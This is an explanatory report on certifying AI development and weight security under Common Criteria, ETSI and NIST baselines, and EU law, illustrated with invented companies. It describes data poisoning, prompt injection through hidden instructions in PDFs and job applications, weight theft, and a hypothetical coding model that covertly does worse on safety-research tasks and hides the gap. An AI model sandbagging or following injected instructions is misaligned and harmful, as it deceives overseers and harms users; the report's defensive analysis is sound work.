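| Configuration management | Every item has a unique identifier, and only authorised people can change it | Datasets, training code, settings and checkpoints |
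| Delivery | The product reaches the customer unaltered | Signed weights on their way to the serving cluster |
| Development security | Premises, staff and computers keep the design secret and intact | The training cluster and the offices |
| Flaw remediation | The developer tracks reported flaws and tells users about fixes | Reports of jailbreaks or poisoned data |
| Tools and techniques | Development tools give predictable results | Training code and its libraries |
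| Development artifacts | The developer can trace the product to the files that produced it | The record of a training run |

At the lowest level of configuration management, the product only needs a version label. Higher levels add source code, known flaws and development tools to the list of controlled items. At the top level, the person who accepts a change cannot be its author, and the configuration management system must automatically find every other item that the change affects. Evaluators inspect a sample of past changes and may try to get around the access controls.

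Common Criteria requires whatever development security measures the product needs, rather than a fixed list. The requirement has two levels, and at the higher one the developer must justify that its measures are sufficient against the attacker the product claims to withstand. Under the flaw remediation requirements, a developer cannot ignore a report because it came from outside the company, and must describe each flaw in enough detail to reproduce it. ISO/IEC's *Patch Management* sets out a further family of requirements for patches.

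### Site visits and the rules for chip makers

Evaluators read the developer's documents, turn the open questions into a checklist, and then visit the site to watch procedures, inspect records and interview staff. For example, they might ask for the names of people who left last year and check when each one's access ended. The developer should not know in advance which records the evaluators will pick. The assurance levels require evaluators to check development security only from level 3 up, so a product can get a certificate at level 1 or 2 without anyone checking the developer's premises.

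Because evaluators decide what is necessary, two laboratories could hold the same factory to different standards. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), which European certification bodies issued for smartcards and similar hardware, sets a common minimum. The site needs a layer that detects intruders and another that stops them, and the second should hold until guards arrive. Two authorised people should be present whenever anyone handles the most critical material. No single person may be able to open a data channel into or out of a protected network. A developer can depart from the listed measures if it shows it still meets their objectives. A certificate under ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass.

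ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) adapts an earlier version of this text for the EU's scheme.

One factory may make many products, so evaluators record their findings in a site technical audit report that other laboratories and certification bodies can reuse for similar products. ENISA (2025) published a method for writing these reports. According to *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* by TrustCB, a Dutch certification body with an interest in this market, several schemes already accepted each other's reports before the EU scheme began. TrustCB's own conditions for reuse, given in *Results reuse from 3rd party Certification Bodies*, include a compatible evaluation method.

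Reusing evaluation results spares a developer from having several laboratories check the same site security. But if one team misses a flaw, the mistake can carry over into many certificates, as may have happened with the EUCLEAK flaw in Infineon's chips.

### One checkpoint from training to service

Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, trains a new model and wants a laboratory to examine its life cycle. An evaluator could collect evidence at each of these steps:

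1. Larkfield collects the training data in 100,000 files. It computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and signs the list. The evaluator asks who accepted each source and recomputes some of the hashes.
2. Larkfield starts the training run. The cluster records the versions of the code, libraries, settings and data list. The evaluator compares this record with the cluster's own logs.
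3. The cluster saves a checkpoint every few hours and records which one it continued from. The evaluator picks a checkpoint, asks for the location of every copy, and tries to open one from an account that should not have access.
4. Staff train the model further on examples of good answers and refusals. The evaluator asks for the same records again, including the versions of any models that graded the answers.
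5. Someone who did not work on the run compares the test results with criteria set beforehand and signs the hash of the final checkpoint. The evaluator checks that this person could not also have altered the file.
6. Larkfield copies the file to the serving cluster, where the software verifies the signature before loading it. The evaluator changes one byte in a copy and confirms that the software rejects it.
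7. The model goes into service. The evaluator obtains the hash of the file on the running servers and compares it with that of the version the laboratory tested.

Step 6 could fall under either of two Common Criteria families. Development security covers moving an unfinished product between the developer's sites, while delivery covers sending the finished product to the customer. Larkfield's customers never receive the weights. Evaluators will examine the serving cluster's staff and guards if Larkfield calls it a development site, but will assume that those measures work if Larkfield calls it the operational environment, although the file is just as valuable there. A protection profile for weight storage should settle this instead of leaving it to the developer.

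The signature shows that Larkfield approved this file and that nobody has changed it since. Signing doesn't test how the model behaves, so a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid signature.

For a small program, an evaluator can check the developer's records by rebuilding the product from its source code and comparing the two copies. Nobody will repeat a training run that occupied thousands of chips for months, but an evaluator could repeat part of it. If Larkfield saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, along with everything needed to resume from them, rerunning the training between two neighbouring checkpoints would take about 0.1% of the original computation. This would be a good test of whether Larkfield had invented its records, but it would probably miss a single act of tampering, because ten intervals chosen at random would include the affected one only 1% of the time.

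The rerun might also not match the original exactly. Chips round their results, and the rounding errors differ when many chips add numbers in a varying order. At the highest level of the development artifacts family, the developer has to explain any functional differences between the original and a regenerated copy. Larkfield could explain why a trillion numbers differ slightly, but not what each difference does to the model's behaviour. It would need to agree with the evaluator on how large a difference to accept, and a careful attacker might hide a change within that limit.

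Treating the training code as a development tool only partly works. Common Criteria requires a tool's documentation to define the meaning of every statement, so that an evaluator reading the source code knows what the compiler will produce from it. The training code is ordinary software in a documented language and could meet this requirement. But the training data also determines what the model does, and no documentation defines what behaviour a particular example will produce.

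### Data that nobody has read

Suppose Larkfield's data includes a billion web pages. Configuration management can identify them all without anyone reading them, if Larkfield hashes their text. If it kept only a list of web addresses, the owner of a page could change its contents after Larkfield had approved it.

Approving the pages is much harder. The Joint Interpretation Library recommends inspecting parts from untrusted sources if altering them could compromise the product, which would include web pages written by strangers. Evaluators normally sample large quantities, but Common Criteria recommends sampling for evidence that is fairly uniform, such as the records of a well-defined process. If an attacker has planted 250 poisoned pages among the billion, a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.25% chance of containing even one. For a 95% chance, someone would have to read about 12 million pages,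 and would also have to recognise a poisoned page when they read it.

Software can screen every page, so the evaluator would do better to examine Larkfield's filter. They could add known kinds of poisoned page to the incoming data and count how many get through. The resulting miss rate would apply only to those kinds, a weakness shared by any safeguard test that uses a fixed set of attacks.

Good records are probably more useful once somebody has found a poisoned page. Larkfield could look up every checkpoint trained on the page, return to the last one before it appeared, and resume training without it. If the page appeared on the first day, Larkfield would have to start training again from the beginning. It might prefer to train the fault out of the finished model, which is far cheaper. It could then test whether the trigger it knows about still works, but it couldn't do the same for unknown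 triggers the same attacker may have planted.

### Remote staff, rented clusters and research copies

The chip makers' rules use the same information classes, such as sensitive and critical, as the points table for rating attacks. Staff may work on sensitive information from home under strict conditions, for instance through a session that leaves no product data on the laptop, but they may not access critical information remotely. According to ICCC, a certifier from Germany's BSI spoke at the 2025 conference about how to model secure remote development.

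Under these rules, Larkfield's researchers could write training code at home, but nobody could open the weights there, since a company would surely class them as critical. Administrators could not change firewall settings or user accounts from home either, so Larkfield would need some of its thirty administrators on site day and night. That would be expensive, but an administrator's home laptop is an obvious target for someone who wants the weights.

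Renting a cluster conflicts with another rule, that systems with sensitive or critical content must not run in a shared computing environment. Larkfield could still rent space in a building with other tenants if physical barriers separated its machines from theirs and it shared no machines or network with them. The developer remains responsible for everything it uses, whoever owns it, so evaluators would need access to the provider's building. Within AI, reusable site reports seem most useful for cloud providers. A provider could commission one report on its walls, guards and technicians for all its AI customers, and each customer's evaluator would then examine only how that customer had set up its own part.

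Copies made for research are the hardest to control. In an example from the same rules, a chip maker shreds rejected chips and must be able to trace the destruction of every piece, which it can do because it can count wafers in and out. Larkfield can log the deletion of a copy it knows about, but it cannot count copies that nobody recorded. If a researcher compresses the weights or trains them further, the new file has a different hash, so a search for the original hash will miss it. Larkfield would be safer if researchers ran their experiments where the weights are stored, because any attempt to take a copy out would then pass through a gateway that could block and record it.

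### When the developer is a model

Suppose Larkfield's engineers have a language model write most of the company's code. The life-cycle requirements were written for human developers, so an evaluator would have to decide whether the model counts as a tool or a developer.

Common Criteria expects tools to give consistent and predictable results, so a language model is hard to classify as a tool when it can write two different programs from the same instruction. The classification would be simple, because the engineer who used the model would be the author, just as a programmer is the author of a compiled program. But naming the engineer may tell an evaluator very little, since someone who used to write 100 lines a day might now be responsible for several thousand, too many to read carefully.

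If the model counts as a developer, Larkfield's configuration list would have to name the model and its version next to each security-relevant item it wrote. The rule that nobody may accept their own work then becomes difficult to apply. Larkfield could have one copy of the model write the code and another review it, but the copies have the same weights and are likely to miss the same mistakes. If training had given the model a hidden aim, both copies would have it. An evaluator should treat the copies as one person and insist on a human reviewer or at least a substantially different model.

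Some personnel controls are easier to apply to a model than to a person. Larkfield can record everything the model does, confine it to one project and withdraw its access immediately. Other controls lose most of their value. Evaluators interview staff to check that they know the security rules, but a model can recite any rule in its instructions, even one it won't follow. Background checks have no direct equivalent, and the nearest substitute is to test how the model behaves at work.

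Such tests could reveal a model that covertly does worse work on some tasks. Suppose Larkfield's model completes 10% of the graded items in coding tasks when the instructions describe the work as safety research, but 16% in matched tasks described as research on making models more capable, and does not disclose the difference.

Development security is meant to prevent outsiders and staff from stealing the design or inserting flaws. This model would instead leave some of its authorized work undone, so access controls and change logs would look normal. If such a model wrote Larkfield's filter for poisoned data, the filter might pass its basic tests and still catch less than it should.

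An evaluator could look for this by giving the model matched tasks under both descriptions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 490 graded items under each description, and more if the model tends to pass or fail items from the same task together. They would have to repeat the test for each new model, because it might behave differently from the last one. A site report that covered work by one model would be weak evidence about a site that had switched to another.

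An open refusal would be much better for an evaluation than covertly poor work, because a person can see the gap and fill it. Larkfield could let its models decline work and record when they do.

Chip designers face a similar problem. According to ICCC, a Qualcomm executive spoke at the 2026 conference about using language models in high-assurance design environments. A company that depends on models this heavily seems unlikely to accept a ban on using them in development, even though a ban would be the cautious choice. A narrower rule seems more realistic. The top level of configuration management already requires the developer to mark which items make up the product's security functions. Larkfield could require a person to read every line of those items, the data filter, the signing software and the safety tests, and let models review the rest.

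## Baseline AI security requirements as early protection profiles

AI developers do not yet have a finished protection profile to claim conformance to, but public bodies in Britain, Europe and the United States have published or drafted general security requirements for AI systems. These baselines name many of the things a profile would protect. Most of their provisions describe what an organisation should do without specifying how an outsider could check whether it worked.

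### A British code that became a European standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to the disposal of old models and data. Each principle contains short provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who chooses to follow the code and "should" marks a recommendation. Most duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model, and on system operators, who deploy it. The code covers companies that build AI only for their own staff, but not academics who build systems purely for research.

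The government intended the code to become an international standard and submitted it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI published nearly the same text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 72 provisions, 49 of which contain a "shall". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

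That deadline applied to standards bodies, and AI companies remain free to ignore the standard. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation, so the standard does not appear to have the legal effect of a harmonised standard under EU law. It could still spread through contracts, because it recommends that companies make sure their outside providers follow it.

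ETSI's May 2025 guide, TR 104 128, pairs the provisions with threats and example measures. It applies them to four cases: a chatbot application, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to a large language model, and a small organisation that gives its model away. The standard refers to a separate specification for assessing conformance, TS 104 216. That specification was still in development in early 2026, according to the British trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI has also announced a report on generative AI that will be more prescriptive where necessary.

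### NIST's control overlays

NIST, the American standards agency, is writing its own overlays to adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI, as the draft SL5 standard does for weights. The project covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the security of AI developers. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the agency renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

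NIST (2026) published an annotated outline for a series with an introductory volume and four volumes of overlays. It planned to release the first two drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The project page, updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than the outline, so the drafts seem to be late.

The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine breakdowns or ranks job applicants. It lists 11 sample controls. NIST would add explanation to all 11 without changing their wording, and would recommend a value for only one, on vulnerability scanning. An organisation would therefore still decide how often to test its defences against data theft.

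NIST also assumes that the organisation already has the controls for a "moderate"-impact system, where a breach would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. That baseline is low for weights that a foreign state might want to steal. NIST intends to revisit the assumption.

The volume for AI developers would be the most relevant to weights and safeguards. NIST (2025) suggests that it could link the catalogue to the agency's draft guidance on misuse of powerful models, if resources allow. The overlays are optional, and NIST describes them as suggestions from which organisations may take as many or as few as they like.

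### Rewriting the provision on weights

The ETSI standard mentions model weights in one provision, which says that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" if weights or training data could be confidential. For examples, ETSI's guide refers readers to its general advice on sensitive data, which includes encryption, role-based access control, and alerts for unusual activity. An evaluator could not use any of this to decide that a developer had failed.

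A protection profile could turn part of the provision into the following:

| Part of the profile | Text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone who has taken over one researcher's account copies the weights from storage. | The standard names the asset. The attacker is invented. |
| Objective | Nobody can copy a useful part of the weights through one account. | Invented |
| Functional requirement | The store shall block a person's account once it has read [assignment: share, at most 1%] of the weight file within any [assignment: period, at least 30 days]. | The guide suggests alerts. The block and both numbers are invented. |
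| Evaluator's test | Log in as a researcher and read the file at full speed, then in small pieces over several sessions, then from two machines at once. | Invented |
| Pass condition | In every attempt, the store blocks the account before it has read more than the stated share. | Invented |

Larkfield, the invented AI company, has a two-terabyte weight file, so one account could read at most 20 gigabytes in 30 days. A thief who stayed just under the limit would need 100 such periods, or about eight years, to copy the file. With ten hijacked accounts, the theft would take ten months, so the profile would also need to limit the number of accounts that can read the file. To test the 30-day period without waiting a month, the evaluator would need a copy of the store with an adjustable clock.

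Writing the profile required several decisions that the standard leaves to each developer. The most important was to replace "proportionate" with a specific thief and limit, though there is no strong reason to set the limit at 1% rather than 2%. The profile also leaves out training data, which the original provision covers, and theft by administrators who can switch off the block.

ETSI's newer *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is closer to what a profile needs. It covers the computers on which models are trained and run. It requires the platform to keep models confidential in storage and in transit, and it prohibits remote access to accounts with full privileges. An evaluator could test the rule on remote access by trying to log in. The specification also recommends that only a designated accelerator be able to decrypt a model. But it concentrates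 on requirements and mechanisms, so a profile's author would still have to write the tests. Its annex on the baseline standard has no entry for the provision on weights.

### Rewriting the provision on testing

Another provision requires developers to ensure that any model they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process". It does not require a particular result, so a developer could release a model that failed every test and still comply with the provision. The standard separately requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but it does not specify how strong an attack the systems must withstand. It recommends independent testers without requiring them.

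A duty to test is not a functional requirement, so the profile's author must first choose an attack for the product to resist. The guide offers one in its chatbot example, where an attacker hides instructions for the model in a PDF file. Suppose Larkfield's chat application can read uploaded files and send email:

| Part of the profile | Text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hidden instructions in an uploaded PDF cause the application to email a user's private files to an attacker. | The guide describes the hidden instructions. The stolen files are invented. |
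| Objective | An uploaded document cannot cause an email that the user has not approved. | Invented |
| Functional requirement | The application shall send an email only after the user approves its recipient, text and attachments in a window that the model cannot control. | The guide suggests human approval for risky actions. The details are invented. |
| Evaluator's test | Upload files from an agreed catalogue of attacks and spend up to a week devising new ones. Then replace the model with a program that keeps trying to send emails. | Invented |
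| Pass condition | No email leaves without approval. | Invented |

Replacing the model with a program that constantly tries to send emails makes the result much easier to interpret. If ordinary code enforces the approval step and stops that program, it should also stop a model that an attacker has fooled. The profile can therefore require zero failures. It would have had to set a permitted error rate if it had instead required the model to recognise and ignore hidden instructions.

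The product could pass this test and still be unsafe, because the evaluator checks that the window appears and that the application waits for an answer, but not whether users pay attention. Someone who approves 50 emails a day will probably stop reading them. ETSI's guide warns developers not to condition people to simply click an approve button.

This profile also covers only one of many attacks. For a company that sells access to a language model, the guide recommends testing for adversarial robustness, model extraction, sensitive outputs, bias, memorised training data and jailbreaks. Bias may not belong in a security profile, but each of the others would need its own threat, requirement and pass condition, so this one sentence in the baseline could grow into most of a protection profile.

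### How much the industry has agreed on

The main argument for using baselines as first drafts of protection profiles is that the industry has already accepted them. The British government's 2024 consultation drew 123 responses, mostly from organisations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Of the respondents, 80% supported the plan for a code and an international standard, and 83% to 90% supported each of the draft's 12 principles. The code builds on earlier guidelines that 19 international partners had endorsed.

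This agreement gives a profile's author a shared vocabulary and a list of assets that includes weights, prompts and configuration settings. The baselines also cover some things that product evaluations tend to miss. For example, employees count as users, so Larkfield would have to test the internal version of its model before giving it to staff.

ETSI set a precedent for adding tests to a loose baseline. Its standard for internet-connected consumer devices lets manufacturers choose their own security solutions. A companion specification gives a method for assessing whether devices meet the standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'*. Germany's BSI says the method makes test results comparable. But the consumer standard was easier to turn into tests because it targets elementary flaws such as easily guessed passwords, and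 an assessor can check for a default password in minutes.

The consultation figures show support for general principles, which is weaker evidence of support for specific limits. A company willing to promise "proportionate protections" might well oppose a limit of 1% in 30 days. The loose wording probably helped produce the agreement, and if so, a stricter text would need new support.

### The risk of hardening them too early

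The baselines appear to be deliberately loose. Under the ETSI standard, system operators are to choose controls with regard to cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", and the standard acknowledges that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with controls in place. It has to suit a bank's fraud detector as well as Larkfield's language model. A limit on copying the weights would make no sense for the organisation that gives its model away. A profile can avoid this problem by covering a narrower class of products, such as stores for weights that a developer keeps secret.

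The objection that strict requirements would lock in immature practice is harder to answer. The guide suggests limiting customers of a language model to "X requests per minute per user" without giving a value for X. Anyone choosing a number in 2025 would have had little evidence for it, and an attacker with several accounts could have got around the limit.

The email requirement shows the harm such a mistake might do. Having the user approve every message may suit a chat application, but not an agent that works while its user sleeps. If the profile required exact conformance, a developer could not replace the approval window with a better defence until someone revised the profile. Meanwhile, every certified product would have to keep a step that many users click through without reading. A revision could correct the mistake, but certificates issued under the old version could stay on the international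 list for up to five years.

This objection is much stronger for the email requirement than for the limit on reading weights. Companies have restricted access to valuable files for decades, and the main uncertainty is where to set the limit. A profile can leave the number as an assignment within a permitted range, so each developer must publish its choice in the security target and buyers can compare the choices. Experience operating weight stores could later justify a narrower range.

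Defences against hidden instructions are less settled. A profile could specify the threat and the evaluators' method of attack but let developers choose the defence. Developers could then replace the approval window as soon as they had something better. The result would be less certain, because a defence that relies on the model's judgement will sometimes fail, and the profile's author would have to decide how many failures to allow.

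## European certification schemes and the AI Act

The ETSI baseline is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes cybersecurity a legal duty for AI systems in sensitive uses. Under the Act, some certificates also create a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat a certified system as meeting a requirement unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption covers much less of an AI system than a buyer might expect, and does not cover the theft of a frontier model's weights.

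### The Cybersecurity Act and EUCC

The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lets the European Commission set up certification schemes for products, services and processes. Every member state must recognise the resulting certificates, and national schemes for the same products, services or processes lose their effect, according to EUR-Lex.

A scheme can offer up to three assurance levels. "Basic" addresses known, simple risks, "substantial" addresses attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" addresses state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The level should match the risk of the product's intended use, according to Prighter's *Assurance levels of European cybersecurity certification schemes*. A scheme may let developers declare their own products compliant, but only at the basic level, according to Hannes Snellman's *Recital CSA 86*. At the high level,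 a national authority must issue the certificate, approve it individually, or delegate the task to a certification body.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* created EUCC, the scheme built on Common Criteria. EUCC has no basic level and does not allow self-assessment. A "substantial" certificate corresponds to level 1 or 2 of the vulnerability analysis, and a "high" certificate to level 3, 4 or 5.

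"High" therefore covers a wide range of security. Without working monitoring, the theft of weights from Larkfield, the invented AI company, scored 18 points, while level 3 covers only attacks scoring up to 13. If its security target assumed honest administrators, Larkfield's cluster could earn a "high" certificate even though a skilled criminal group could copy the weights in an afternoon. Buyers can at least see the difference, because the EUCC label also shows the vulnerability analysis level.

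Larkfield would also struggle to get a certificate at level 4 or 5. EUCC reserves these levels for products, such as smartcards, that have agreed evaluation methods, and for products with a suitable protection profile on the scheme's list. A national authority can approve an exception, but only if neither agreed methods nor a suitable profile is likely to become available in the foreseeable future. Work on an AI profile could weaken a developer's case for an exception before the profile is ready to use.

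Applicants promise to advertise a certificate only within its scope and to sell only products "strictly identical" to the one evaluated. The certificate or the accompanying report must state whether the certification covers the whole product or only parts of it.

### The cloud scheme and the revision of the Act

Larkfield sells a service from a rented data centre, so a scheme for cloud services would suit it better than EUCC, which certifies products. ENISA has worked on a cloud scheme, called EUCS, since 2019, but governments disagreed over whether the most trusted providers must be immune from non-European law. The Commission had not adopted EUCS by January 2026 and does not appear to have done so since.

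That month the European Commission proposed replacing the whole Act with *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which would expand certification and strengthen ENISA. The EU could also recognise foreign certificates that offer equivalent assurance, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2*. Parliament has provisionally scheduled a committee vote for January 2027 and a plenary vote for March, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in April in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*. The AI Act's presumption refers to schemes under the 2019 Act, so lawmakers will need to carry that reference over to the new Act.

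### The duty in Article 15

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs a safety assessment, such as a medical device (Annex I), or if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.

Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness mostly concerns errors and faults that arise without an attacker. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must take measures against five things:

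- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with a pre-trained component
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The word "appropriate" does not give providers a specific threshold to meet. The presumptions of conformity therefore matter, because a provider that applies a recognised standard or obtains a recognised certificate has less to justify.

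### What a certificate or declaration covers

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements "in so far as" the certificate covers them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 42*). If the certificate covers passwords and encryption but not poisoned data, the provider has to prove its defences against poisoning some other way.

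Even a certificate that covered all five items would give no presumption of conformity with the Act's accuracy or robustness requirements. A recruitment system, for example, could resist every attack and still rank applicants badly. The certificate also would not cover the Act's separate requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

EUCC certificates probably cover few of the AI Act's AI-specific cybersecurity requirements, since ENISA's feasibility study found that the scheme would first need new components and profiles. Article 42(2) also requires the scheme's references to be published in the EU's Official Journal. The regulation that created EUCC was published there in 2024, but it is unclear from the article whether this is enough.

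The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU and provides a second route that needs no certificate. Under its Article 12, reproduced in Prighter's *High-risk AI systems*, a high-risk AI product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer's processes must meet a further set, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

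The last condition requires the declaration to cover the AI Act's requirements as well, so a manufacturer cannot claim compliance by securing its login page while ignoring poisoned data. The route explicitly leaves the duties on accuracy and robustness in place. In 2026 lawmakers copied the rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find, and did not intend to change its effect.

A certificate cannot always replace a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission requests and then cites in the Official Journal. Manufacturers of some products in Annex I may skip the outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. The amended AI Act allows this only if harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission adopts as a substitute, cover all the requirements for high-risk AI. An EUCC certificate is neither, so it does not allow a manufacturer to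 skip the assessor.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, including the presumption in Article 42 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for the uses in Annex III |
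| 11 December 2027 | Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for the products in Annex I |

The presumption took effect 16 months before the earliest duty it helps to meet. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA* gives the date for the Cyber Resilience Act. On that date, recruitment systems will have had to comply with Article 15 for nine days without being able to use the Cyber Resilience Act route.

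A provider that sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing *prEN 18282*, a standard for Article 15's cybersecurity duty. It begins with a process much like the start of a security target. The provider identifies its assets, vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks matter. The provider then selects measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems in Article 15, and tests those measures.

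The tests include attempts to poison the training data, attack the model with adversarial inputs and extract confidential information. The provider has to state what the simulated attacker knows. A mandatory annex lists the assets specific to AI, which CLR Labs uses in its protection profile.

Article 15 leaves it unclear whether a customer who gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse counts as an outsider exploiting a vulnerability. The draft helps with this question by defining direct prompt injection as an attack in which someone supplies instructions to make a system behave contrary to its intended use, a definition that many jailbreaks fit. But the draft's chapter on measures has only about a page on threats to generative models, much less than it has on data poisoning.

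The draft's treatment of stolen weights is harder to apply. Its definition of model theft includes copying a model's parameters through direct access, which covers downloading the weight file. But the draft leaves the conventional security of servers and networks, which is most likely to prevent such a theft, to other standards. A provider could therefore follow the draft closely and still have a badly configured storage server.

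The draft promises objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. It also lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility makes a laboratory's verdict harder to reproduce. If each provider also sets its own acceptance criteria, two products could pass with very different failure rates.

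The public enquiry on prEN 18282, in which national standards bodies collect comments, began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its target date. Germany accepted comments until 15 July, according to DIN (2026). Publication was planned at the time for 12 January 2027, which now looks hard to meet. By October, only one standard for the AI Act had been published, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). Even once published, prEN 18282 would create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

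The Cyber Resilience Act's standards are also at an early stage. The first appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### General-purpose models and their weights

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models such as Larkfield's fall under a separate chapter of the AI Act, even when high-risk systems are built on them. If Larkfield's model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires Larkfield to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring protection for weights, but "adequate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" in Article 15.

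Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, must define a security goal that names the attackers their measures should withstand, including non-state outside groups and insiders. The code's measures include a register of the places that hold the weights, encryption, tight limits on access, and checks for insider threats. A signatory may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

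The code is closer to a security target than the ETSI baseline is, because it names the attackers a company must defend against. These roughly match the attackers in RAND's SL3, but each company still interprets the terms itself. The code also has no equivalent of the Common Criteria evaluator who logs in as one administrator and tries to export the weight file.

No certificate creates a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models, because Articles 42(2) and 42(3) concern only high-risk systems. Companies can rely on the code of practice to show compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but according to the 2026 amendments, such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard could grant one, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. If Larkfield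 obtained an EUCC certificate for its weight store, regulators could consider it as evidence but would not have to presume that Larkfield complies.

Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has also prohibited providers from marketing systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it. The explanatory text mentions refusal training and content classifiers. Under that text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A laboratory could measure that reduction, but the result would not create a presumption of compliance under Article 42, because the ban is not part of Article 15.

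### A recruitment product with one certified chip

Suppose Brightwater, another invented company, sells a small server that ranks job applications. The server sits in the customer's office and stores the applications in encrypted form. A secure element inside the server holds the encryption keys and has an EUCC certificate at assurance level "high", with level 5 vulnerability analysis. To rank the applications, the server sends their text to Larkfield's model over the internet.

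Annex III lists recruitment, so Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027. Brightwater will assess its own compliance, since only biometric systems on that list may need an outside assessor. The presumption would matter mainly if an authority later questioned that assessment.

Brightwater might expect the chip's certificate to give it at least a partial presumption. But Article 42(2) applies to high-risk AI systems "that have been certified", and nobody has certified the server. On the most natural reading, the chip's certificate gives Brightwater no presumption at all. A more generous reading would treat the chip as a certified part of the system, but the presumption would still extend only to what the chip does:

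| What could go wrong | Does the chip's certificate help? | Evidence Brightwater would need |
|---|---|---|
| A thief extracts the keys from a stolen server | Yes, as technical evidence | The chip's certificate, and proof that the server uses the chip correctly |
| A hacker enters through the server's update function | No | Tests of the server, or a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| An applicant hides an instruction in white text to be ranked first | No | Tests with altered applications |
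| Someone has poisoned the model's training data | No | Records and test results from Larkfield |
| The system ranks qualified applicants too low | No | Accuracy tests, which no cybersecurity presumption replaces |

The hidden instruction is the clearest case for Article 15, because an outsider alters the system's output with a crafted input. The chip would still work correctly during the attack.

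Brightwater could pay for a composite evaluation of the whole server, building on the chip's certificate. Planned standards for smart cards under the Cyber Resilience Act already refer to this kind of evaluation under EUCC, according to iTeh Standards. The evaluation would give the server its own certificate, but Brightwater would have to decide whether to include Larkfield's model in it. If Brightwater left the model in the operational environment, the evaluation would not cover the hidden instruction. If it included the model, a server running Larkfield's next version would no longer be strictly identical to the certified one.

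The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar boundary. It treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design. Larkfield designed its model for thousands of customers, so the model probably falls outside Brightwater's product. Brightwater's declaration would still have to demonstrate the protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires, including protection against hidden instructions.

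Brightwater can test altered applications itself, but it cannot inspect Larkfield's training data. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that Brightwater needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The agreement could require Larkfield to provide records of its data sources, results of poisoning tests and notice before it replaces the model.

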